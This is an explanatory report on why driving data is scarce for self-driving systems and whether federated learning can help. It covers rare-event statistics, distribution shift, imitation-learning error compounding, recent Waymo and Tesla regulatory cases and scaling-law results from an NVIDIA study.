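# Data scarcity in self-driving systems and what federated learning can do about it

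## What do self-driving systems learn from, and what is federated learning?

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a human driver. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on recordings of driving instead of writing out rules by hand. Most recordings come from ordinary trips, which contain few of the situations in which a mistake would hurt someone. Federated learning is one proposed way around this shortage. Many cars or companies train one shared model together while each keeps its own recordings.

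### From sensors to a path

A driving system has to work out what is around the car (perception), estimate what will happen next (prediction) and choose where to go (planning). Suppose a cyclist is riding toward a parked van. Perception uses readings from the cameras, and in many cars also from radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), to detect a cyclist 20 metres ahead on the right, moving at 5 metres per second, and a stationary van 10 metres further on. Prediction estimates that the cyclist will probably swing out into the lane to pass the van. Planning picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds, perhaps slowing down to stay behind the cyclist. A controller then converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

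Developers used to build a separate module for each task, and often several for perception alone. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Alphabet's Waymo recalls when separate modules detected pedestrians, tracked cars and noticed when a light turned green. Engineers can inspect what passes between modules and see which one failed. But if a perception module reports a cyclist only as a box with a position and a speed, the planner has no record of the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which a human driver would have noticed. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA and three universities, gives both problems as reasons for the move to end-to-end driving models. Each of these is a single model that turns sensor input directly into a planned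 path or control commands, and training adjusts all of it at once to improve planning. Improving such a model depends more on finding the right data than on fitting software parts together.

An end-to-end model doesn't have to produce an intermediate list of objects, and without one it is hard to tell whether the car braked for a cyclist or for a shadow. Many recent designs therefore combine the end-to-end and modular approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design in which engineers train the parts jointly, as in an end-to-end model, but the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts that people and programs can check. A separate onboard safety layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

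### Training examples and their labels

A training example pairs an input with the output that the model should have given. The second half of the pair is the label.

For object detection, the input might be one camera image and the label a list of the objects in it that matter, such as pedestrians and trucks, each with a category and a rectangle marking its position. Labels for three-dimensional detection give each object's position in metres, its length, width and height, and the direction it faces. The model predicts its own boxes and categories, a formula measures how far they are from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce that difference. Anything missing from the label counts as background, so if nobody drew a box around a mattress lying on the road, the example trains the model to ignore mattresses.

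Imitation learning trains a model to copy what human drivers did in recorded situations. In the NVIDIA study, each example contains three images taken at the same moment by cameras facing forward, left and right, plus the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The label is the path the car took over the next three seconds, recorded as 15 points, one every fifth of a second. Training adjusts the model to bring its predicted points closer to the recorded ones.

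The model also needs to know the route. At a junction, turning left and carrying straight on may both be good driving, and the image alone cannot show which one the recorded driver chose. Naumann and colleagues therefore added a navigation command to each example, giving the type of manoeuvre, its distance ahead and the angle of the turn. They left out the car's past movements because a model can score well on predicting the next three seconds by extrapolating them, without learning much from the images.

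The source of the labels depends on the task. For object detection, people traditionally drew the boxes by hand, which is slow and expensive. Developers now leave much of this work to large models in a data centre, which can run for longer and with more computing power than a model in a car, and can use later frames to identify a blurry shape. A label produced by a model instead of a person is called a pseudo-label, and it carries over any mistakes the model makes. In imitation learning, the driver's actions serve as the labels, though some automatic work remains. The NVIDIA team, for example, used software to derive navigation commands from map data, then inspected the rare odd cases by hand. In the resulting dataset, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes.

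Not every company still learns mainly from human driving. Waymo relied heavily on manually driven miles in the past, but its driverless miles now far exceed them. A model called the Critic searches the driverless miles for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case to use as training data. The system also trains in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards and penalties for its own actions instead of copying a recorded driver.

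### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Developers test a trained model in two ways, and the results can differ considerably. In open-loop evaluation, the model proposes a path from recorded sensor data without controlling a vehicle, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the recorded driver took. The test needs only a recording, so it is cheap and repeatable.

Open-loop tests can miss errors that would build up in a real car. If a model always plans a path ending 20 centimetres too far to the right, its error in an open-loop test stays at 20 centimetres, because each new image comes from where the human driver was. In a real car, each plan would start further to the right than the last, and the wheels would soon be against the kerb. Open-loop tests also penalise harmless differences, such as passing a parked van a little more slowly than the recorded driver did.

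In closed-loop evaluation the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next. Naumann and colleagues used both kinds of evaluation. For the closed-loop tests they ran their models in NVIDIA's simulator, where a rule-based controller turned each predicted path into control commands, and measured the average distance between failures. They consider such measures much closer to real driving ability. Closed-loop testing is harder, though, because the simulator has to produce believable images and road users. Waymo uses "open-loop" in a slightly different sense, for simulations in which the tested car can move but the traffic around it repeats its recorded movements regardless. If the tested car brakes hard, a vehicle whose real driver would have stopped may hit it from behind.

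### Driver assistance and driverless service

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. This is driver assistance, however capable the software. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, the system drives within a defined area and under defined conditions with nobody ready to take over, and it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.

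Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance. In October 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company's robotaxi software would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Until then, owners have to supervise the system. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system step by step is the wrong way to reach level 4, because a system meets the full range of situations only when it is solely responsible for the car. Both companies are defending their own business plans. One advantage of supervised driving as a source of data is that each time the driver takes over, the car can record both what the system was about to do and what the driver did instead.

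Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) classes its system as level 4. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million). The company estimates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury-causing crashes over the same distance, based on a human benchmark that excludes freeways. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service operated in 14 cities in September.

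Driverless cars still get help from people. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the company's filings with the California regulator, that its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026 and remote staff assisted them 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles.

The other operators are harder to compare, because they count different things:

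- Tesla announced in early December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles with a supervisor, and gave a crowd-sourced count of about 1,300 vehicles. Two months earlier Tesla had put its driverless total at just under 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Getting from there to 10 million would take growth of about 20% a week, which is possible but steep.
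- Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and had passed 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in total by the end of October, as 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported. Baidu calls these autonomous kilometres and does not say how many of them had no safety driver on board.

Even Waymo's mileage has not covered every situation. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from all the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Its surface-street service continues, with more than half a million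 trips a week. The company had already stopped freeway rides in May over the same kind of mistake, issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles, and started again in late July. Waymo opened freeways to its public service only in November 2025, so inexperience may be part of the trouble. But road works are also hard to learn, because the cones, signs, lane shifts and workers are rarely arranged the same way twice. They belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are individually rare but together matter for safety.

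### Federated learning

Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, trains a shared model while leaving the data where it is. For example, two cars of the same make, one in northern Norway and one in Arizona, might start with identical copies of an object detector. The Norwegian car records reindeer on a snow-covered road, and the Arizona car records a dust storm in which trucks appear only as pale outlines. Each car trains its copy on its own recordings, which changes the copy's parameters, and then sends the new parameters, but no images, to a server. The server averages the two sets of parameters, usually giving more weight to the car with more data, and sends the result back to both cars for the next round. After enough rounds, both cars have a detector that has learned from both the reindeer and the dust storm recordings, although neither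 the server nor either car ever held both. The participants can also be companies or national data centres, each with a large collection of data that it cannot or will not share.

Federated learning appeals to developers of self-driving systems because there are so many private cars on the road. Waymo's recall suggests its fleet has a few thousand vehicles. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, according to 苏, and in Europe alone, more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres with the system. Many other makers sell cars with cameras and driver assistance. Together, these cars must encounter reindeer, mattresses, dust storms and badly marked road works every day, though any single car may go years without seeing one. Their recordings are too large to send to the maker in full, and they show faces, number plates and the owner's front door.

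Learning together from these rare situations without sharing recordings may be harder when more cars take part. In the example with two cars, half of the participants had seen a reindeer. With a million cars, the parameters from the one that saw a reindeer are averaged with those from 999,999 others, so they may have little effect on the shared model.

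## In what sense is driving data scarce?

Driving data can be scarce in five ways. A developer may have too few hours of recordings, too few safety-critical events (crashes, near-crashes and moments when a wrong action would cause a crash), too few labels, or too little coverage of the places, weather and road customs its cars will meet. Or the data may exist but be held by someone who cannot or will not share it. Having enough data in one of these respects doesn't guarantee having enough in the others. Waymo has recorded hundreds of thousands of hours, and its cars still drove into a freeway construction closure in November 2026.

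### Hours of driving, and who holds them

University researchers depend mostly on public datasets, and several of the best known are short. nuScenes, a standard test for perception models, comes from about 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. The perception part of the Waymo Open Dataset has 2,030 recordings of 20 seconds each, or 11.3 hours, according to a table in *CROWD* (2026), a paper about a dashcam video dataset. nuPlan, a dataset for training and testing planners, is much larger at 1,282 hours.

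Some newer collections are larger or cover more countries. *PAVE* (2025) contains over 140 hours from production cars, including models by NIO, XPeng and Tesla, labeled as human or automated driving. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026) lists the company's own open dataset at 1,727 hours. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses footage from 28 countries, supplied by the data company NATIX. Only 100 hours of it were public in August 2026, though NATIX plans to release more than 2,000.

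Company datasets are much larger. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's models on 447,000 hours of driving covering 5.6 million miles. They selected this data from nearly 6 million trips, all driven by human safety drivers rather than the software.

| Collection | Hours | Where or how recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 9.7 | 14 European countries |
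| Waymo Open Dataset (perception) | 11.3 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View |
| nuScenes | 15 | Boston, Singapore |
| PAVE | over 140 | Production cars, human and automated driving |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore |
| NVIDIA's open dataset | 1,727 | 25 countries |
| NATIX footage | about 5,500 | 28 countries, 100 hours public |
| Waymo's planning study | 447,000 | Safety drivers, not public |

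Waymo's dataset has about 260 times as many hours as NVIDIA's and 30,000 times as many as nuScenes. The hours are not quite comparable, because the Waymo models in this study take in the positions and speeds of road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. But the study also used only part of Waymo's data. The company measures its full store in exabytes, or billions of gigabytes.

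Tesla's potential supply is larger still. If the cars with its 1.74 million FSD subscriptions each drive 12,000 miles a year, they cover about 21 billion miles, 3,700 times the distance in Waymo's study. Most of that driving doesn't end up in a dataset, though, because most of what the cameras capture never leaves the car.

A few firms have a great deal of driving data, while most researchers have little. Even public data can come with conditions. The licence for NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* allows developers to use the data only for internal work on automated driving with NVIDIA technology. Privacy and data-transfer laws may also stop companies from pooling their recordings, even when they are willing to.

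### Crashes per mile

Even Waymo has few recordings of serious crashes, because serious crashes are rare. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 36,640 US traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. The newest rate, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year, so the full-year figure is better for calculations.

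NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* reports 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes, or about 0.92 crashes per death. At the 2025 death rate, that makes 1.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles, somewhat less than Waymo's driverless total, would encounter about two. A million private cars each driving 12,000 miles a year, somewhat more than the American average of about 10,600 per registered vehicle, would cover 12 billion miles and encounter about 122 in a year. One such car would encounter a fatal crash about once every 8,200 years.

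Less serious crashes are much more common. The table below applies the 2024 rates for injuries and police-reported crashes to the same distances and to the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's planning study.

| Distance | Fatal crashes | People injured | Police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million miles | 0.06 | 4 | 11 |
| 200 million miles | 2 | 150 | 375 |
| 12 billion miles | 122 | 8,900 | 22,500 |

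These numbers are rough. The rates include motorcycles and heavy trucks, count a collision between two cars once although both could record it, and leave out near-crashes, which don't appear in police reports. Still, the last row shows why private cars attract interest. A million of them would have more police-reported crashes in a week than Waymo's whole driverless fleet would have in 200 million miles at human crash rates, but almost every crash would involve a different car.

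Rarity makes it hard to prove that a system is safe, too. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are at least as safe as people. Let *F* be the chance of a failure (here, a death) in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is *R* = 1 − *F*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. If that chance is still high for a car that is only as safe as a human driver, a clean record proves nothing, because luck could explain it. The testers want it down to 5%, which corresponds to a confidence *C* of 95%:

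$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of *R* is almost exactly −*F*, so *n* is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. The 2025 rate gives 272 million, almost exactly Waymo's driverless total at the end of June 2026. But the formula requires that no deaths occur in those miles, and it assumes that the driver never changes, whereas developers keep updating the software.

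Testers need to cover more miles once deaths occur. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, they need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years. A million private cars would cover the distance in about nine months, but the result would apply to the software only if the software did the driving. By contrast, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the software's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

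Estimating the probability *p* of a rare event to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(*p*ε²) samples, according to O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. If the event happens once in a million samples, an estimate accurate to within 10% takes about 100 million samples.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events also cause a problem in training. Each training step uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each model parameter. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that when useful events are very rare, most examples carry no information about them, and the gradient is mostly noise.

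Their formal statement begins with a model whose parameters are θ. Its score in a situation *x* is *f*_θ(*x*), and training looks for the θ that gives the highest average score over all driving. Let *X* be the gradient from one situation. The usual estimate of the true gradient is the average over *n* situations:

$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i$$

Liu and Feng then divide all situations into ordinary ones, *A*, and rare critical ones, *B*. They assume that the gradients from ordinary situations cancel out on average, so that only critical situations push the model in any consistent direction. In that case a second estimate, which replaces every ordinary gradient with zero, has the same expected value:

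$$\mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \,\mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

Here the symbol $\mathbb{I}_B$ equals 1 for a critical situation and 0 for an ordinary one. Their theorem compares σ₁² and σ₂², the variances of the two estimates before dividing by *n*. If the typical size of a gradient (strictly, its average square) is the same in critical situations as in ordinary ones, then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\rho_B}$$

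where ρ_B is the share of situations that are critical. Liu and Feng suggest one in a million as a plausible share. The ordinary average then has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one.

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Every ordinary moment pushes it up or down by 1 with equal chance, and every critical moment pushes it up by 1. If one moment in a million is critical, the true gradient is 0.000001. The noise in an average of *n* moments is about 1/√*n*, so it takes a trillion moments before the noise is as small as the signal. If the pushes from ordinary moments are set to zero first, a million moments are enough. This filtering greatly reduces the training needed, but the cars still have to drive through a million moments, on average, to record one critical moment.

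The factor of a million depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy at the same time. The first, that ordinary situations cancel out, holds only when the model has already learned ordinary driving. Liu and Feng defend the second, that gradients are equal in size, by pointing to the start of training, when a network's parameters are still random. Once a model handles ordinary traffic well, that traffic should produce only small gradients. If ordinary moments in the example push by 0.1 instead of 1, filtering reduces the variance by a factor of ten thousand. That reduction is still large, so the argument holds, but the factor of a million is not a measured value.

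Rarity also seems to be less of a barrier than the word "curse" suggests. In 2022 Liu and Feng judged autonomous vehicles to be significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars now have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would. Injuries are nearly 70 times as common as deaths, though, so this is weaker evidence about the rarest events. Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, less than a tenth of the hours in nuPlan. Learners rarely practise near-crashes and instead reason from what they know about the world. A model that could do the same would need fewer recordings of rare events.

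### Finding and labelling the rare moments

The filtered estimate works only if someone can tell which moments are critical, and Liu and Feng consider this the hard part. The model has to learn from near-misses in which the car did the right thing as well as from crashes. And most of a crash recording may be ordinary driving, up to the moment when another car swerves.

On this view, a company with a large archive already has many of the cases it needs but has trouble finding them. Waymo's automated search of its own driving data fits this view. In the planning study, Baniodeh and colleagues also filtered the recordings and removed near-duplicates before training.

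Critical moments are hard to find, as well as hard to learn from, because they are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is critical, and a detector catches 99% of critical moments while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In a million moments, it would find 99 of the 100 critical ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. A person checking the results would go through about a hundred clips for each real case. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more critical moments.

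*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses data in which ordinary examples outnumber critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. The usual remedies are to repeat the few critical examples, which encourages the model to memorise them, or to discard most ordinary examples, which loses information. In the paper's method, one model discards the obviously ordinary moments, a second classifies what remains, and a final stage adjusts the second model using only episodes that contain a critical event. The method caught more events with fewer false alarms than the older methods, but the tests used a simulated moon lander and a simulated walking robot, not vehicles in traffic.

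The search is harder with private cars, because the maker's staff can't look through recordings that stay in the car. The car's software has to detect useful moments itself, whether the car then trains on the recording or uploads it. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and treats a disagreement as a sign that the moment may be worth keeping. They found no details of how well it works.

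A clip still needs labels after it is found. One hour of video from a single camera at ten frames per second contains 36,000 images. If a person spent a minute drawing boxes on each, labeling the hour would take 600 hours. Pseudo-labels, which a model generates, save most of that work, but a model trained on few examples of overturned trailers is likely to label one badly, so the shortage of labels is worst for the rarest events.

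Imitation learning needs no bounding boxes because it uses the driver's recorded actions as labels. These labels are unreliable in a crash, since the driver's action may be the mistake that caused it. To learn from the crash, a developer needs a person or another system to supply a better action as the label.

### Places, weather and customs

A dataset can be large and still show very little of any one place. NVIDIA reports that its 1,727 hours of driving cover more than 2,500 cities, an average of about 41 minutes per city. One city's recordings could easily miss winter or the hour when schools close. The Zenseact dataset averages about the same amount per country. The NATIX footage covers Europe, North America and Japan, so a model trained on it alone would have no examples of traffic in India, Africa or South America.

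Coverage gets harder as conditions combine. For example, 10 kinds of weather and light, 20 road layouts, 25 countries and 10 mixtures of road users make 50,000 combinations. NVIDIA's dataset would give each about two minutes if it were spread evenly. Real recordings are far from even, so dry daylight on familiar roads fills most of the hours and many combinations are missing.

Mathematicians call this growth in combinations the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng distinguish it from the curse of rarity but argue that both apply to driving. Critical events are rare, and they can happen in any of the 50,000 combinations. A model's training data may include many cyclists swerving on dry roads and none swerving on ice.

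### Rare and unforeseen situations

Driving situations can be rare, meaning that at least one car has met them, or unforeseen, meaning that no car has. Sharing what cars have learned can help with rare situations, such as reindeer on a snow-covered road, because some cars have recordings of them. For unforeseen situations there is nothing to share. For example, before rental electric scooters spread through cities in the late 2010s, no search of driving recordings would have found crowds of people riding them.

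Whether a situation counts as rare or unforeseen depends on how closely one describes it. The exact arrangement of cones and trucks that confused Waymo's cars near San Francisco may never have occurred before, but cars meet freeway closures every day. For the model, the distinction depends on how much of what it learned from other closures applied to this one.

Kalra and Paddock's formula also indicates how much a single fleet may have missed. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles without meeting some situation, its operator can be 95% confident only that the situation comes up less than once in about 67 million miles. A million private cars could still meet it as often as 180 times a year. Much of what one company has not foreseen may therefore be merely rare on the roads as a whole, which is the best statistical argument for learning from private cars.

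Some situations arise only because nobody is driving, which is part of Waymo's case for driverless experience. A pedestrian may step out to test whether the empty car will stop, or a police officer may signal to a driver who isn't there. A million private cars would record few of these situations, because each has a person at the wheel.

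## Why do learned drivers fail in unfamiliar situations, and does more data help?

A learned driving model is most likely to fail in situations unlike its training recordings. More recordings make models better at predicting what a human driver would do next, but studies disagree about whether they also make the car drive better. Failures can have other causes, such as a model that is too small, inadequate sensors, or training that never let the model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Regulators' files on recent failures mostly describe causes other than a lack of data.

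### Distribution shift

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average error over the recorded situations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the sensor input, *y* is the label, *f*_θ(*x*) is the model's output, and ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. Each kind of situation occurs with frequency *p* in the recordings and *q* on the road, and the difference between *p* and *q* is the distribution shift. A situation that is common on the road but almost absent from the recordings has hardly any influence on training. The model still outputs a path in that situation, based on patterns that held elsewhere, and often nothing in the output shows that the path is a guess.

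Weather mainly changes the input. A model may have learned to find the edge of the road from the contrast between grey asphalt and green grass, and snow removes that contrast. A new place can also change the correct action. After stopping at a red light, a driver may turn right in most of the United States but must normally wait in Europe. Two nearly identical images then need different labels, so adding American recordings could make a model worse at European junctions unless it also receives its location as an input. When a new object such as a delivery robot appears, a detector with a fixed list of categories must either assign it to one of them or treat it as background, and a planner that relies on the detector's output may miss the robot.

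Even a varied dataset covers these conditions unevenly. Naumann and colleagues matched their NVIDIA dataset to the mix of conditions in real driving, so 84% of it is daytime driving and 70% is on dry roads. Snow or ice makes up 5%, or about 410 of the full 8,192 hours, and rural roads make up 4%, or about 330 hours. If the conditions were independent, only about an hour and a half would show a snowy rural road at night.

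The NVIDIA team tested its models in regions absent from the training data, so the results show how well a model drives on new streets. But the test recordings had the same mix of weather, light and road types as the training recordings, so the study does not measure how a model trained mostly on dry roads would perform in a hard winter.

Common situations also influence training more than rare ones, a problem called class imbalance. After training on 8,192 hours of driving, the NVIDIA model predicted the car's position three seconds ahead with an average error of 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 metres in lane changes and 1.73 metres in turns. Turns made up only 5.2% of the data, so they contributed about a tenth of the total error. A change that made turns 10% more accurate and lane keeping 2% less accurate would raise the average error, so training would not favour it.

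### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, the model's own driving can cause distribution shift, a problem researchers call covariate shift. The training examples come from situations that human drivers reached. Once the model is in control, a small steering error may leave the car half a metre from the kerb and pointing at it, a position the recorded drivers were almost never in. With few examples of this, the model makes a larger error, which takes the car further from the situations in its training data.

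Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a model makes *T* decisions on a trip. In the situations a human driver would have reached, it departs from the human's action with average probability ε. Each bad decision costs at most 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of a trip, for the learned driver $\hat{\pi}$ or the human driver $\pi^*$. Then

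$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from assuming the car never recovers from a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake during the trip is at most *T*ε, and a single mistake can spoil at most *T* decisions, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is at most *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in ten minutes. If ε is one in a million, the chance of a mistake on the trip is about 0.6%. An average mistake comes halfway through and spoils the remaining 3,000 decisions, so the expected damage is 18 bad decisions. On a 20-minute trip, the chance is 1.2% and an average mistake spoils 6,000 decisions, so the expected damage is 72, four times as much for a trip twice as long. The formula's upper bounds are 36 and 144, because mistakes might cluster at the start of the trip. If the car could recover from every mistake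 immediately, the damage would only double, from 0.006 to 0.012 bad decisions.

This is a worst case, and real cars often drift a little and recover. But it shows why more recordings of good human driving help only slowly. They lower ε, and ε has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the bound constant when trips become twice as long.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) in 2011. The model drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the model reached, and developers add these examples to the training data, then repeat the process. If an expert can always recover from the model's mistakes with little further damage, the total damage grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². The method needs a different kind of recording, not just more recordings. Drivers provide similar recordings when they take over from a driver-assistance system.

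### Failures in regulators' files

In a series of cases in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were flashing or their stop arms were out. In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

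Lack of data is not an established cause here. NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The filing lists a conflict between two rules as the cause and does not mention training data. One guess is that too few recordings of stopped buses made the new prediction method worse.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the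 stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker made the direct error, although a model that could read the bus's signals reliably would not have needed the worker's answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

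Missing data is a more plausible explanation, though still an unproven one, for the failures at freeway closures that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo's July 2026 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the failures to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A model trained on too few examples would be expected to miss an unusual arrangement of cones, but a car could prioritise the wrong hazard even if it recognised every cone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once for entering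 closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

A self-driving car can recognise a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too deeply flooded to drive through.

Tesla's FSD has had trouble in poor visibility, and its sensors are the suspected cause. It relies on cameras alone, since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened a deeper investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles in March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not detect that glare or airborne particles were impairing the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before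 impact. It sometimes lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The "data and labeling limitations" that NHTSA mentions at Tesla concern the company's records of crashes in which FSD was engaged, not the data that trained the system. The agency suspects that these limitations led to under-reporting. More recordings of fog and glare could teach a model to recognise when it cannot see and warn the driver earlier, but they could not restore detail that the camera never captured.

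### What more hours bought in NVIDIA's study

The clearest measurements of how extra data affects performance come from scaling studies. Researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The simplest scaling law is a power law, *y* = β*x*^*c*, where *y* is the error, *x* is the amount of data, and β and *c* are constants, with *c* negative. Every doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage.

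Naumann and colleagues trained on ten datasets, from 16 hours up to 8,192, doubling each time. Each dataset contained all the smaller ones. Their main measure was the final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the car three seconds ahead. They compared four formulas and found that a power law with a floor fitted the overall error best. With the error scaled to about 1 at 16 hours, the fit was

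$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where *x* is in hours. The second term shrinks as data grows, and the 0.543 stays however much data the developer adds.

At 8,192 hours, *x*^−0.396 is 0.0282, so the second term is 0.038 and the error is 0.581. To cut the error by 1%, the model has to reach 0.99 × 0.581, or 0.5755. Solving the formula for *x* gives

$$x = \left(\frac{y - 0.543}{1.358}\right)^{-1/0.396} \approx 12{,}400 \text{ hours}$$

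which is about 4,200 more than the team had. The same calculation for larger gains gives the figures below. The published numbers differ a little because the team did not round the formula first.

| Cut in error | Extra hours from the rounded formula | Extra hours as published |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,200 | about 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,800 | about 29,000 |
| 5% | 289,000 | 273,000 |
| 6% | about 3.6 million | not given |
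| 6.6% | unlimited | not given |

Unlimited data of the same mix would remove only the second term, which is 0.038 out of 0.581, or about 6.6% of the error. The average miss would shrink from 91 centimetres to about 85. The formula predicts an improvement of just over 5% from training on as many hours as Waymo used in its planning study.

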